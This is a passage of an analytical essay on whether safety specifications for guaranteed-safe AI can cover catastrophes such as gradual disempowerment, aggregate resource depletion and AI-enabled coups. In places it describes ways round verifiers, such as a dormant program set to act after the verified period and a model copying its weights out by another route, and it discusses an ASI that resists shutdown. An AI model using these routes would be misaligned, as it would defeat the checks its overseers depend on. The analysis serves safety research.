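Delayed effects cause problems even on a small board. Turner and colleagues describe a system that will be shut down unless it disables its off switch within two steps, and whose only auxiliary goal is to stay on. Disabling the switch at the first step is worth 1/(1 − γ). Doing nothing is worth γ/(1 − γ), because the system could still disable the switch at the next step, so the difference is exactly 1. With γ = 0.996, the penalty would be 250 if disabling the switch were compared with actually being shut down.

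Their remedy is to simulate several steps of inaction after each choice and then compare the results. By then, the system is on in one branch and off in the other. They looked nine steps ahead, so they would miss an effect that begins at the tenth step. Krakovna and colleagues include all later steps, but with a discount. At a discount factor of 0.99 per day, an effect that begins in five years has about a hundred-millionth of the weight of one that begins today.

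A system whose specification covers fifty years could, in the first year, install a dormant program in the controllers of every power station, set to destroy the generators in year fifty-one. Technicians could delete the program on any day of the fifty years, so the change would remain reversible. During that time the program would harm no one and use hardly any power. A verifier that checks only what happens during the fifty years, and whether people could still reverse it, would find no violation.

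Reachability makes this worse by assuming the best possible strategy. The technicians can delete the program only if they know about it, but the formula is based on the fastest route back, even if nobody would think of taking it. The same problem arises with a new epidemic. When one person is infected, a perfectly informed health service could end the epidemic by isolating that person for a few weeks. In practice, nobody may notice until thousands are infected, when the epidemic may already be irreversible.

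A longer period would cover the year in which the generators fail, but it would make the world model less dependable. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a property proved over n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 1 in 10,000 per day, this lower bound is 96 per cent after one year and 16 per cent after fifty.

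*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses a version of AUP in a framework for keeping AI systems open to correction. For settings where an adversary can modify the system, it likewise offers certification over a finite horizon. Drafters could add a condition for the last day, such as that the system has left no harmful process running. But to check this, the verifier would have to know what every process would do afterwards, so verification would again have to cover the longer period.

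### Do large harms need large means?

Resource limits avoid much of this modelling. The argument for them is that a large effect requires a large amount of some resource, such as energy, money, machines or thought. A system with little of each may still do harm, but surely not on the scale of a civilisation.

The argument is good for harm that the system powers itself. A one-megaton nuclear explosion releases about 4 × 10¹⁵ joules, and a system limited to one kilowatt would take about 130,000 years to use that much. It also couldn't run a robot army or dig a canal across a continent. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) likewise associates minor impact with a limited set of actions, but allows that a few actions may have large effects. That exception matters because launching somebody else's missile may take no more energy than pressing a key.

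Limits on hardware are also among the easiest properties to check. Dalrymple and colleagues' list of achievable early projects includes chips that provably work only in a certain place or for a certain time, or that people can slow down remotely. *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (Young, 2025) proposes physically enforced bounds that don't depend on the state of the software. A fuse that cuts the power at one kilowatt would work even if the world model were badly wrong about politics or biology.

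But a fuse limits only what passes through it, and some processes gather their own resources once they have started. A virus takes energy and materials from the cells it infects. If the number of infections begins at b and doubles every T days, then after t days it is

b × 2^(t/T),

until the virus starts to run out of people to infect. With a doubling time of three days, a single infection would become eight billion in about 99 days if nothing slowed it. Reducing the start from a thousand infections to one would delay the outcome by only 30 days. To keep infections below a million, the permitted start falls below a single infection once the period exceeds about sixty days. No positive budget is small enough, so the specification has to forbid the release itself.

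Computer worms behave similarly. The Slammer worm of 2003 was 376 bytes long and infected most of the vulnerable computers on the internet within about ten minutes. Its author supplied almost none of the computing power it used, because each infected machine scanned for others to infect.

A limit on how fast data can leave a system shows the value and the weakness of resource limits. At 1,000 bits per second, an AI model whose parameters fill a terabyte would need about 250 years to copy itself to another machine. This is strong protection if the system has no other way out, but a worm the size of Slammer would get through in three seconds. And if a copy of the large model escaped by another route, such as a stolen disk, the limit wouldn't apply to it. The copy could use stolen computers, and earn money to rent more.

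Drafters might count the resources used by everything the system sets in motion. This would cover the worm, the virus and the copy, but it would also count the electricity used by millions of ovens against a recipe website. The drafters would need an exception for people who freely choose to bake, and would then have to decide which choices are free and which downstream processes belong to the system. The resource limit would become another property that depends on a detailed world model, rather than one that a simple meter on a power cable could check.

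### Gaps that overlap and gaps that don't

The table compares the properties on six catastrophes. It assumes that the drafters set sensible thresholds, that "reversible" means reversible by the system, and that the resource limit covers only what the system uses directly.

| Catastrophe | Boundary preservation | Reversibility | Low impact (AUP) | Resource limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A robot army kills millions | Excludes | Excludes | Excludes | Excludes |
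| New canals leave a region without water, and people die | Permits | Excludes | Excludes | Excludes |
| A system acquires control of weapons and never uses it | Permits | Permits | Excludes | May permit |
| A system releases one engineered virus | Excludes | Excludes | Excludes | Permits |
| A few messages provoke a nuclear war | Permits | Depends on how the model treats people's reactions | Depends on how the model treats people's reactions | Permits |
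| A dormant program acts after the period ends | Permits | Permits | Permits | Permits |

Boundary preservation and resource limits complement each other well. Resource limits can catch the canals, which need enormous machinery but don't cross anyone's skin, and boundary preservation can catch the virus, which enters millions of bodies using hardly any resources. AUP adds protection against an AI gaining power, which neither of them reliably prevents. Reversibility and low impact overlap much more, because both compare possible futures in the same world model, and relative reachability is nearly a special case of AUP.

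The entries for the virus also depend on the model predicting its spread from the first infection to the last. If the model treats the first release as harmless, or the period ends a week after the release, boundary preservation, reversibility and low impact can all fail together. A physical resource limit does not depend on that model, but it still permits the virus.

The protection gained by combining the properties therefore depends on whether they miss the same catastrophes. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four misses one catastrophe in ten. If the misses were independent, all four would miss only one catastrophe in 10,000. If half of each property's misses were the same late or untraced catastrophes, all four would miss at least one in twenty, and adding a fifth property that also missed those catastrophes would not lower that figure.

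## Catastrophes made of individually acceptable steps

Reversibility, low impact and the other generic properties restrict what one system does. Thousands of systems can each satisfy every property and still cause a catastrophe through their combined effect or through how people use them. Let Sᵢ be the set of trajectories on which system i satisfies every property. All n systems comply on the intersection S₁ ∩ … ∩ Sₙ, which may still contain catastrophic trajectories (members of C).

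Drafters could instead write properties about the world, for instance that every region keeps enough drinking water. Such a property would rule out water shortages regardless of who caused them. But a verifier attached to one system can prove only what follows from that system's outputs, so it can't guarantee that other systems won't drain the river. davidad's 2022 plan partly avoided this problem, because one proof could have covered a single top-level policy acting for everyone. He no longer thinks the necessary international coordination is feasible, and without it the world will contain many systems with different owners.

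### Decisions handed over one at a time

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how humanity could lose control of its civilisation without any AI system seeking power. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but more because these institutions have always needed human labour and thought. Labour has received about 60 per cent of American GDP for over a century. A government funded by taxes on workers has a reason to educate them. If AI did the work instead, that reason would weaken. The paper compares the result to states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them.

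The table gives a simplified version of the process in one country.

| Step | Why the generic properties permit it |
|---|---|
| A firm lets an AI system choose its suppliers and saves money | The firm agreed, nobody is hurt, and the firm can cancel the contract |
| Competitors follow, then hand over hiring and investment as well | Each system gains a little power, and its baseline already includes the earlier handovers |
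| Wages dwindle, and the government comes to live on taxes from AI profits | No single system has much effect on wages, and each stays within its budget |
| The government automates its offices, courts and police | Officials authorised every purchase |
| Voters want the decisions back, but few people can still do the work and the government no longer needs their cooperation | The systems only continue what they were doing the day before |

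By the last row, the loss may be permanent, yet no system has done anything new that a safety property could forbid. Kulveit and colleagues say this drift can occur even while each AI system follows its own local specification.

Requiring each handover to be reversible does not exclude the process, because handovers that can be reversed individually may not be reversible together. Suppose a thousand hospitals each replace twenty schedulers with an AI system, and four hundred trained schedulers remain in the country. Any one hospital can go back to human schedulers within a month, so each contract passes the test. If all thousand try at once, there are only enough schedulers for twenty of them. The pool also shrinks over time, since young people have little reason to train for work they expect machines to take over.

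In the milder of two outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live comfortably on dividends or a basic income in a booming economy that they no longer direct. In the more severe one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until some people cannot afford necessities. If enforced, davidad's guaranteed minimum of resources would rule out the severe outcome but permit the milder one, which would still count as an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition if humanity never regained control of its future.

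Estimates of this risk are personal guesses. Kulveit and colleagues quote one from Andrew Critch, who also formalised boundaries. He sees an additional 50 per cent chance that humanity gradually cedes the Earth to AI and goes extinct as a result, through pollution, resource depletion or armed conflict. He places most of that probability between 2030 and 2040.

### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) thinks events are unlikely to unfold this way. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, contain only feedback that makes matters worse. People in these scenarios slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas he expects real people to interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight over it. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of a new technology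 opening a door that people decide whether to walk through. Expectations can also change what happens. A rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail, and a widespread belief that AI will disempower people could likewise provoke them to act before it does.

Jedlička is right that Kulveit and colleagues don't specify how much resistance would be enough to prevent gradual disempowerment, or how late that resistance could come. But they do consider the objection that people would notice and coordinate. They answer that companies that profit from replacing workers will use the money to influence politics and culture, and that firms and countries that hold back will lose ground to those that don't. Jedlička offers historical analogies against this, which he calls mainly heuristic, but he doesn't estimate how often resistance to a profitable technology succeeds. The resistance he expects isn't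 entirely reassuring either, because he thinks the spread of AI may bring major social conflict, which could prevent gradual disempowerment but cause a different disaster.

The criticism also doesn't show that the short list is sufficient. If people avoid this catastrophe by striking, voting and going to court, their safety depends on the institutions that let them do so. A specification would then have to ensure that AI systems leave those institutions working, and none of the properties in the table does that.

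### Institutions as boundaries and people as players

One remedy is to draw boundaries around institutions. In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, davidad agrees "to first order" that boundaries might extend to them. A parliament would then have an inside where members deliberate, a passive boundary that receives petitions and draft laws, and an active boundary through which it votes. Tampering with the vote count would bypass these channels and so violate the boundary.

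Gradual disempowerment happens through normal channels. Ministers ask an AI system for a draft, legislators read another system's summary, and the bill passes. Infiltration is therefore zero, as it was for the lamp that controlled a person's every turn. Protecting boundaries may later do harm. A fully automated ministry that no longer serves anybody could still have a strong boundary, because Critch's definition depends on whether a thing maintains itself, regardless of who benefits. A rule that protected the ministry might protect it from voters who wanted to reform it.

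davidad's hope of forbidding systems to exclude humans from cooperation is closer to what the problem requires. He suggests using boundaries to locate people in the world model and then treating them as players in a cooperative game. They would count as players even if the system could predict them so well that it would more naturally treat them like background characters in a video game. He adds that he hasn't thought much about this idea.

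A small calculation shows what it would need. Suppose a factory owner and a worker can make goods worth 100 together and nothing apart. The Shapley value gives each player the average of what they add when they join first and when they join second, so each receives 50. Now suppose AI lets the owner make x without the worker. The worker's share becomes

(100 − x) / 2,

which is 10 when x is 80 and zero when x is 100. The worker is still a player in the game but receives nothing, because the others no longer need them.

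To prevent this, drafters could give the worker a veto, which brings x back to zero by rule. But if all eight billion people had vetoes, hardly anything would happen. Drafters could instead guarantee the worker a share, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that redistribution shifts the problem to the state, which gains economic leverage over people who depend on it. Choosing between vetoes, shares and votes is a constitutional decision, and people have made it in very different ways.

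That leaves much of the matter to governance. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly concludes that, because there is no single responsible agent or defining event, much of the risk management has to happen downstream, by managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met. Kulveit and colleagues propose mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, limits on what AI systems may own, and measurements such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes. They regard such limits mostly as stopgaps, because the incentive to evade a limit grows with the value it sacrifices, and if only some countries adopt it, the richest economies may end up being the ones where people have the least control. They judge that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

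Nora Ammann, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* and directs ARIA's programme, raises the same concern in her 2026 thesis for ARIA. She asks whether institutions can absorb verified AI without losing the channels through which people keep those institutions roughly aligned with human interests, and she lists this as an open challenge that requires social science. So although her programme is building the verifiers, she does not expect verification to settle the question.

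### A cap that is safe for ten systems

Harm can also accumulate without anybody giving up a decision. Suppose farmers above an aquifer use AI systems to run their pumps, and the specification limits each system to pumping 1,000 cubic metres a day. The aquifer holds 1.8 billion cubic metres of water, and rain restores 1 million a day.

| Number of systems | Water drawn per day, in cubic metres | Result |
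|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | Rain could replace it a hundred times over |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | Rain just replaces it |
| 10,000 | 10,000,000 | The aquifer is empty after 200 days |

A single system that drained the aquifer would fail several tests on the list, but when ten thousand systems each do a ten-thousandth of the work, every one of them passes. A pump doesn't touch anyone's body. Rain could replace the water it draws in a day in under ninety seconds, so the effect looks reversible. Its impact is tiny, because the aquifer runs dry only 32 minutes sooner than if the pump had done nothing. It also never exceeds its resource limit.

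Caps on probability work the same way. If a verifier proves that each system has at most a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, the bound on the chance that at least one system does so is one in 100,000 for ten systems and about one in a hundred for ten thousand.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) note in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that minor harms may be tolerable in isolation but compound in the aggregate. People also can't count on AI systems to restrain themselves. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 test in which groups of AI agents shared a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even with the best of fifteen language models, the resource survived in only 54 per cent of cases. Newer models may do better, but people drafting a specification would want more than good average performance.

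### Limits on the whole population

Adding a property about water to each pump's specification would not be enough. If a pump's verifier has to allow for anything the other pumps might do, it can never prove that the aquifer will last, so it blocks every plan. If it assumes that the other pumps will draw moderate amounts, its proof depends on a limit that nobody has agreed to.

Permits would solve this. Let uᵢ be the amount that system i draws per day, pᵢ the amount its permits allow, and L the most that the aquifer can supply. A registry issues permits whose total never exceeds L, and each verifier proves that its own system stays within its permits. Then

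Σ uᵢ ≤ Σ pᵢ ≤ L.

Proofs about individual systems now combine into a proof about the whole population, and the rule "never use more than your permits allow" is generic. Fisheries already use such quotas. Hammond and colleagues suggest related measures for AI, such as a limit on how many agents may interact or a charge similar to congestion pricing on roads.

But L is not generic. Somebody has to know the hydrology of that aquifer and notice in advance that a resource is shared and could run out. Hammond and colleagues give a trivial example in which AI assistants reserve a table at every restaurant in town so that their users can decide later. Restaurants never needed a rule against this because phoning them all was too tedious. Many other social arrangements work only because people are few and slow, and nobody has a complete list of them. Permits must also bind everyone, because a farmer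 who runs a pump with unregistered software can drain the aquifer even if everybody else's proofs are valid.

A limit on the total can also be very conservative when the danger comes from timing. Suppose ten thousand systems may each raise or lower their electricity demand by one megawatt, on a grid with 1,500 megawatts in reserve. If they choose independently and at random, the standard deviation of the total change is 100 megawatts, so the reserve is ample. If they run on the same AI model and respond to the same price in the same second, the change could be 10,000 megawatts. A registry guarding against this could admit at most 1,500 systems.

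Markets have already had a milder version of this problem. On 6 May 2010 the American stock market lost about a trillion dollars in fifteen minutes. Later research concluded that high-frequency trading algorithms contributed to the crash by exploiting temporary imbalances, though they did not cause it. Exchanges can respond with circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far. Circuit breakers are attractive for a population of systems because they work without anyone knowing which system is at fault. But stopping has to be safe, and if ten thousand controllers of a power grid stopped at once, they might cause a blackout.

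Neither quotas nor circuit breakers help when harm comes from the way systems' abilities combine rather than from the total amount of some activity. One narrow system might plan chemistry experiments, another predict the properties of molecules and a third operate laboratory equipment. Hammond and colleagues warn that such systems, once connected, could design dangerous compounds that none of them could design alone. Drafters who checked each system separately would find nothing wrong, so someone has to test the connected group, which requires knowing which systems are connected.

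Experts disagree about how distinct this danger is. One anonymous participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, suspects that people will lose track of millions of interacting agents. Another comment in the survey describes multi-agent systems as more a catalyst of other risks than a separate risk. The aquifer example fits the second view, since people overused water long before AI. The disagreement matters little to someone drafting a cap, because a cap that ignores the number of systems fails on either view.

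### Lawful orders and the seizure of power

In the next scenario, a president intends the catastrophe and AI systems carry out her orders. Over several years, with the legislature's approval, she buys verified systems to manage official buildings, computer accounts and patrol drones. As soldiers and police officers retire, she replaces them with more systems. Before an election she expects to lose, she orders the building system to close the electoral commission for a safety inspection. Another system suspends the judges' accounts, and drones take up positions around parliament.

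The drones never cross anyone's boundary, because nobody dares to walk past them. Closing the building and suspending the accounts count as reversible, as locking the parliaments did, because the systems can undo both. The operation uses little energy. AUP's penalty is also small, because the president gains the power while each system can do roughly what it could the day before.

Kulveit and colleagues explain that automation removes a check on governments. A government normally has to avoid antagonising its security forces and the people they come from, because soldiers can refuse an order. Suppose a coup needs a thousand officers to comply and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that all of them comply is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. Real officers watch one another, so the true chance would be higher. But a thousand copies of one AI model given the same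 order may all respond alike. If they do, and the model has a 1 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all of them comply is 99 per cent.

Verification could make this worse. If the specification requires a system to carry out every order from an authorised user, proving that the system meets it also proves that the system won't refuse the president. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to find such obedience attractive, because reliably controlled AI officials would not challenge authority out of personal conviction.

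Boundaries around institutions help more here than they do with gradual disempowerment, because locking an electoral commission out of its offices interferes with its work far more clearly than sending it a draft does. But governments also lawfully close unsafe buildings, dissolve parliaments and declare emergencies. To distinguish lawful from unlawful interference, the specification would have to include the country's constitutional law, even the parts that lawyers dispute. A rule against excluding people from cooperation has a similar problem, because courts lawfully exclude people when they send them to prison.

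A more generic safeguard would require several independent bodies to approve any order above a certain scale. The army's systems might, for example, act inside the country only with signatures from three of five named institutions. A verifier can easily check signatures, and the rule restores some of the protection that came from needing many people. But it fails once the president has appointed the heads of three of the five, which she can do over a few years through appointments that are each lawful.

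Relying on governance is a particular weakness here because the rule has to restrain the people who govern. Such a rule works best if it is adopted before anyone controls enough AI systems to ignore it. Hammond and colleagues point to American legislation that requires human oversight of nuclear strategy decisions. A similar law could require humans in police and army units, but a government facing a rival with fully automated forces would be under pressure to repeal it.

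### Standing by while another system acts

A verified system may also do nothing wrong while an unconstrained one causes the disaster. Suppose a verified system manages orders for a network of biology laboratories. A separate group runs a powerful AI with no specification, and that AI designs a pathogen and orders the parts through several companies. The verified system has enough data to recognise the pattern and could alert the authorities, but its specification doesn't require this. It therefore fills the one order it received, for a harmless component, and the group releases the pathogen a month later.

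The verified system crosses no boundary, and filling a routine order is neither irreversible nor expensive. A limit on harm relative to inaction cannot create a duty to help either. If D is the harmful outcome, π the system's policy and ∅ the policy of doing nothing, then Ammann's form of specification limits the excess

P(D | π) − P(D | ∅).

A system that does nothing has π = ∅, so its excess is exactly zero, however easily it could have prevented the deaths.

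The plan davidad originally proposed was supposed to end the acute risk period, so it is a weak defence of the sufficiency hypothesis to say that the specification isn't at fault for catastrophes caused by unconstrained systems. If those systems carry a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe per year, proofs about the compliant systems do not reduce that risk.

If drafters added a duty to prevent catastrophes, they would have to decide how sure a system must be before it acts. Suppose developers start 10,000 large training runs a year and one of them is dangerous. A detector that catches 99 per cent of dangerous runs and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones would produce about a hundred false alarms for each true one. Authorities could investigate that many warnings, but a system required to stop flagged runs by force would attack about a hundred harmless projects. If every compliant system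 in the world had this duty, they might all act on the same false alarm.

### A night watchman

It would be safer to give the duty to one system with a narrow mandate. Neyman (2025) proposes this for artificial superintelligence (ASI) in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*. The name comes from the night-watchman state, an idea popularised by Robert Nozick, in which the government does little beyond protecting people from violence and theft. After writing the essay, Neyman learned that davidad and the researcher Eric Drexler had been thinking about a very similar idea in 2022.

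The night watchman would prevent invasions, genocide and large-scale bioterrorism, and leave ordinary murders to the police. If it saw one country preparing to invade another, it would warn that country and, if necessary, destroy its weapons without injuring anyone. It would also stop other developers from building comparably powerful ASIs, or audit those ASIs to make sure they would not do anything the night watchman is supposed to prevent. This duty directly addresses the unconstrained system. Neyman also wants the night watchman to prevent permanent lock-in, including authoritarian rule enforced by AI, so it might stop the president too.

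The mandate is short but complicated to apply. Neyman accepts that the major powers would have to negotiate over cases like Taiwan, perhaps agreeing on an explicit exception that he would regret. For unforeseen cases, he suggests a panel that works like a court, or a rule for simulating a fair bargain between the powers. A commenter asks what should happen if a state brutally oppresses one region and the region tries to secede. Any answer favours one side, and the people drafting the mandate may have reason to favour the state, because they represent states, most of which have regions of their own.

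The night watchman also needs exemptions from the generic properties, because it must gather resources, improve itself to stay ahead of other AI systems, and resist shutdown except through a procedure agreed in advance. AUP would penalise nearly all of this. On the democratic account of domination, people stay free under the watchman only if they can change its mandate. Neyman wants changes to require a consensus of the world's major powers, so most people would have no direct say. A commenter objects that a global monopoly on violence comes alarmingly close to global authoritarianism, and would prefer several night watchmen with separate territories between which people could move. Having several would weaken the monopoly, but a watchman with lax rules could let an unconstrained system develop and threaten everyone else.

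Neyman's proposal also assumes that researchers have mostly worked out how to train AI systems they can trust, whereas guaranteed-safe AI is meant to work with systems that nobody fully trusts. A commenter notes that gradual disempowerment could continue even if the night watchman worked perfectly. The same commenter thinks that enforced peace might ease the problem by reducing the pressure on states to compete economically. Kulveit and colleagues' account gives this some support, since it includes military competition among the reasons governments would automate, but enforced peace wouldn't remove the competition between firms.

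Another option is to make unconstrained systems less dangerous without policing them. Ammann's programme now concentrates on resilience, starting with secure software, because international agreement on mandatory verification has become less likely. A verified operating system can withstand an attack even if nobody knows who launched it, and it doesn't require anyone to hold a monopoly on force. This approach protects people only where somebody has built the defence, and defences against a new pathogen are much harder to build than defences against a computer worm.

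## Whether any finite list can be complete and still permit useful work

Drafters could add a property to rule out each of these catastrophes, such as a quota for the aquifer or a multiple-signature requirement for the army, but somebody might then find a catastrophe that the longer list permits. Several writers argue that this would never end, because no finite list can be complete. If they are right, nobody needs to find more examples to show that a list is incomplete.

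### Information about harm

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues from information theory. Let O be the true classification, which labels every state of the world harmful or harmless, and let I be the information in the specification. The entropy H(O) is the number of bits of uncertainty about the label before anyone consults the specification, and the mutual information I(O; I) is the number of bits that the specification removes. Young's theorem is that, if harm is external to the specification,

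I(O; I) < H(O).

Some uncertainty would then remain however many rules the drafters added.

The proof sketch is by contradiction. Since O is external, it contains information that the specification lacks. But if the specification were perfect, the two sides of the inequality would be equal, and the specification would determine O completely. The inequality must therefore be strict. Young compares the specification to a map, which can't contain all the information about its territory.

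For any two quantities, the mutual information is at most the entropy. The theorem adds only that they are never equal, and this depends entirely on the first step. If "external" just means that the facts about harm don't depend on what the drafters write, the step fails. Suppose a state is harmful exactly when a boiler is hotter than 200 degrees, and the drafters write "never exceed 200 degrees". The temperature at which the boiler becomes dangerous doesn't depend on the rule, yet the rule labels every state correctly while leaving out everything else about the boiler, so the mutual information equals the entropy. If "external" instead means that the specification always lacks some information about harm, the step is valid, but it assumes what the theorem is supposed to prove.

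Young accepts that engineers can specify a quantity like tensile stress with only a small gap, but thinks harm is different because people attach different meanings to the word. If P(m) is the share of people who understand harm in sense m, the "semantic entropy" of harm is H(O) = −Σ P(m) log P(m). Young conjectures that no formal system can guarantee alignment when H(O) is above zero. In support, Young infers from H(O) > 0 that the specification must fall short of H(O), which doesn't follow. For example, a coin toss has 1 bit of entropy, and looking at the coin gives you the full bit.

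People do disagree, though. In Young's main example, a medical system told to minimise harm can treat either five patients with moderate injuries or one with severe injuries. Some people would minimise the total harm and others the worst individual harm. Young suggests estimating H(O) from such disagreement and gives an illustrative figure of 0.8 bits, which would result if about a quarter of people disagreed with the majority in each case. No rule based only on the patients can predict which answer a randomly chosen person will give, so there is a gap. But this gap measures how much people differ from one another, and a specification can have a large one without permitting any catastrophe.

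### Rules that err on the safe side

Suppose a system is equally likely to propose any of 1,000 plans, ten of which are catastrophic. The table compares three specifications. Its last column gives I(O; I)/H(O), which Young calls the safety-capability ratio.

| Specification | Catastrophic plans permitted | Harmless plans permitted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids every plan | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Forbids the ten catastrophic plans and 90 harmless ones | 0 | 900 | 0.42 |
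| Forbids nine of the catastrophic plans and nothing else | 1 | 990 | 0.86 |

Young treats a higher ratio as better alignment and a lower one as more danger. By this measure, the best of the three specifications in the table is the only one that permits a catastrophe. It scores well because it labels 999 plans correctly, whereas the cautious specification in the middle row mislabels 90 harmless plans.

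Complete coverage requires only that S ∩ C be empty. The inequality concerns exact classification, which also requires S to contain every harmless trajectory. Conservative properties are not meant to meet that second requirement, so even if the theorem is true, it does not show that a list of them would permit a catastrophe.

Drafters could err on the side of caution and forbid everything that any reasonable person calls harmful, but this causes problems when people disagree about what is harmful. It would cause few problems with pandemics, because almost everyone considers them harmful. In the medical example, however, it would forbid both treatments and leave all six patients untreated.

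Young's later paper on the computational, informational and physical foundations of AI safety describes harm as ambiguous as well as external. That is a better premise, but the paper still concludes that the specification is incomplete, and a conservative list does not need a complete one. The paper also reports a proof that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. A verifier can block any plan it fails to prove safe in time, so this difficulty would again reduce useful work rather than safety. The physical bounds that Young proposes as a remedy are themselves conservative, since a fuse limits a machine without any definition of harm.

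*The Alignment Trap* (2025) argues that real-world safety combines so many independent and arbitrary rules, such as statutes and taboos, that no feasible neural network could store them all and remain generally capable. It also argues that safe behaviour may be extremely rare. A Boolean function on m inputs gives a yes or a no for each of the 2^m possible input combinations, so there are 2^(2^m) such functions. If only one of them is safe, it is one of 256 functions for three inputs and one of more than 10³⁰⁸ for ten.

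The paper's example of a uniquely safe function is the one that always outputs zero. This function is as rare as any other, but "always output zero" describes it fully. Rarity would be a problem if drafters picked functions at random, but they don't. The storage argument has the same flaw, because a short rule can cover a set whose exact boundary would take volumes to describe. For example, a system that publishes nothing complies with every country's laws and taboos against publishing, without storing any of them.

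### An objective that leaves something out

An incomplete specification may do no harm until a powerful system starts to optimise. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) work out when an incomplete objective leads to disaster. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world, but a robot's objective includes only some of them. The person's utility rises with every attribute, but resources are limited, so past some point the robot can increase one attribute only by reducing another. The robot pursues its objective as far as the limit allows.

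The main theorem needs two more conditions. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every u, the feasible states with utility of at least u form a compact set.) Second, at least one attribute that the objective omits must be able to fall far enough. For any given level, the person's utility ends up below it if the lowest possible value of the omitted attribute is low enough.

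Suppose a robot divides the water in a valley. Let x be the water that reaches the crops and y the water left in the river for the towns, each measured from a reference level, so that either can be negative. The limit is x + y ≤ 10, and the utility is

U = −2^(−x) − 2^(−y).

Each unit of water lost doubles the harm from that shortage. This example meets the conditions above. The robot's objective is to maximize x.

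| Crops, x | River, y | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | −0.25 |
| 5 | 5 | −0.06 |
| 8 | 2 | −0.25 |
| 10 | 0 | −1.00 |
| 20 | −10 | −1,024 |

At first the robot does good, because the crops are dry and the river is full. Once the crops and the river each have 5 units of water, moving more does more harm than good, but the robot continues because each unit for the crops still improves its objective. It stops when the river can't fall any lower. If that limit is −10, the utility is −1,024. If the limit is 3, the robot stops at x = 7 with a utility of about −0.13, which is better than where it began. Leaving something out of the objective is therefore catastrophic only if that thing can get bad enough.

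A safety specification consists of limits, and a system can satisfy a limit completely. If the rule were that the crops must get at least 5 units, the robot could stop at 5 and would have no reason to take more. But in guaranteed-safe AI the limits usually constrain a system that is still maximising something, such as a harvest or a profit. Suppose the drafters protect the towns by requiring y ≥ 3 but forget the wetlands downstream, whose water is z. The total is now 15, z can fall to −10, and the utility includes a third term, −2^(−z). A robot that maximises x takes the river down to exactly 3 and the wetlands down to −10, and the utility is about −1,024 again. So the result also applies to limits whenever the system never stops maximising its objective, because the attributes on the list end up at their limits and the rest can fall as far as physics allows.

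Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show how to avoid this. If the robot must hold every unmentioned attribute constant, and its objective agrees with the person's utility on the rest, any gain in the objective is also a gain in utility. This requirement is an ideal form of low impact, and it is generic because nobody has to name the attributes. They admit that it is hard to make a robot avoid affecting a large and unknown set of things. In the valley with only crops and a river, the requirement would also prevent the robot from doing its work, because all ten units are in use at the start. If the river has to stay at 8, the crops have to stay at 2.

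Without that protection, a robot could improve its objective slightly while destroying an enormous amount of something the objective doesn't mention. The best result the person can then guarantee is no gain, by switching the robot off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell get a better guarantee by assuming an efficient robot, which takes from unmentioned attributes only what it uses for its objective, and a person who revises the objective at regular intervals. In the valley, the person would first ask for more water on the crops, since the third unit there is worth 0.125 and the eighth unit in the river only 0.004. They would stop the robot when the crops and the river had 5 units each. Revising the objective repeatedly in this way guarantees improvement, provided the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to react.

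Revision also requires the person to notice that the river is falling and to know that this matters. It therefore helps mainly against slow harms that people recognise, as does renewing a list of properties every week.

### Finitely many rules

In an online discussion of davidad's plan, one commenter doubts that any finite set of rules about what one must and must not do (a "finitely specified deontology") would ensure existential safety. The commenter sees ethics as a style of behaviour that can be described by many theories, perhaps infinitely many, none of which completely covers another. On this view, a single rule is unlikely to capture that style.

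A finite rule can cover infinitely many cases, as a speed limit covers every speed above it. In *A list of core AI safety problems*, davidad argues that only a statement about all cases of some kind can rule out failures in situations that nobody has tested, and that people can sometimes prove such statements. He hopes for guaranteed bounds on the probability of catastrophe. He doesn't expect a proof that no unlucky coincidence will ever lead to one, because nobody will know enough about the world.

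A finite list that works also exists, since the single rule "take no action" is enough for a machine that has never done anything. If the world model has finitely many trajectories, drafters could in principle forbid each catastrophic one. The commenter's claim is therefore plausible only for lists that people could actually write and that leave the system something to do.

The commenter's example is more troubling than the general claim. An AI automates the whole economy, waits until people can no longer run it themselves, and then stops maintaining the machinery that keeps them alive, all without crossing anyone's boundary. A defender of boundaries replied that if the AI had agreed to support people, breaking the agreement would be a kind of theft. Drafters could turn this into a rule, such as requiring a system to give a year's notice before it stops work. The rule would help if a year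 is long enough for people to relearn how to grow and distribute food, but it might not be.

The example also shows that "take no action" is a safe fallback only while people have some other way of getting the job done.

### Paralysis

Some finite lists of safety properties can rule out every AI catastrophe, at least for systems that nobody depends on. It is harder to find a complete list that still permits enough useful work to be worthwhile.

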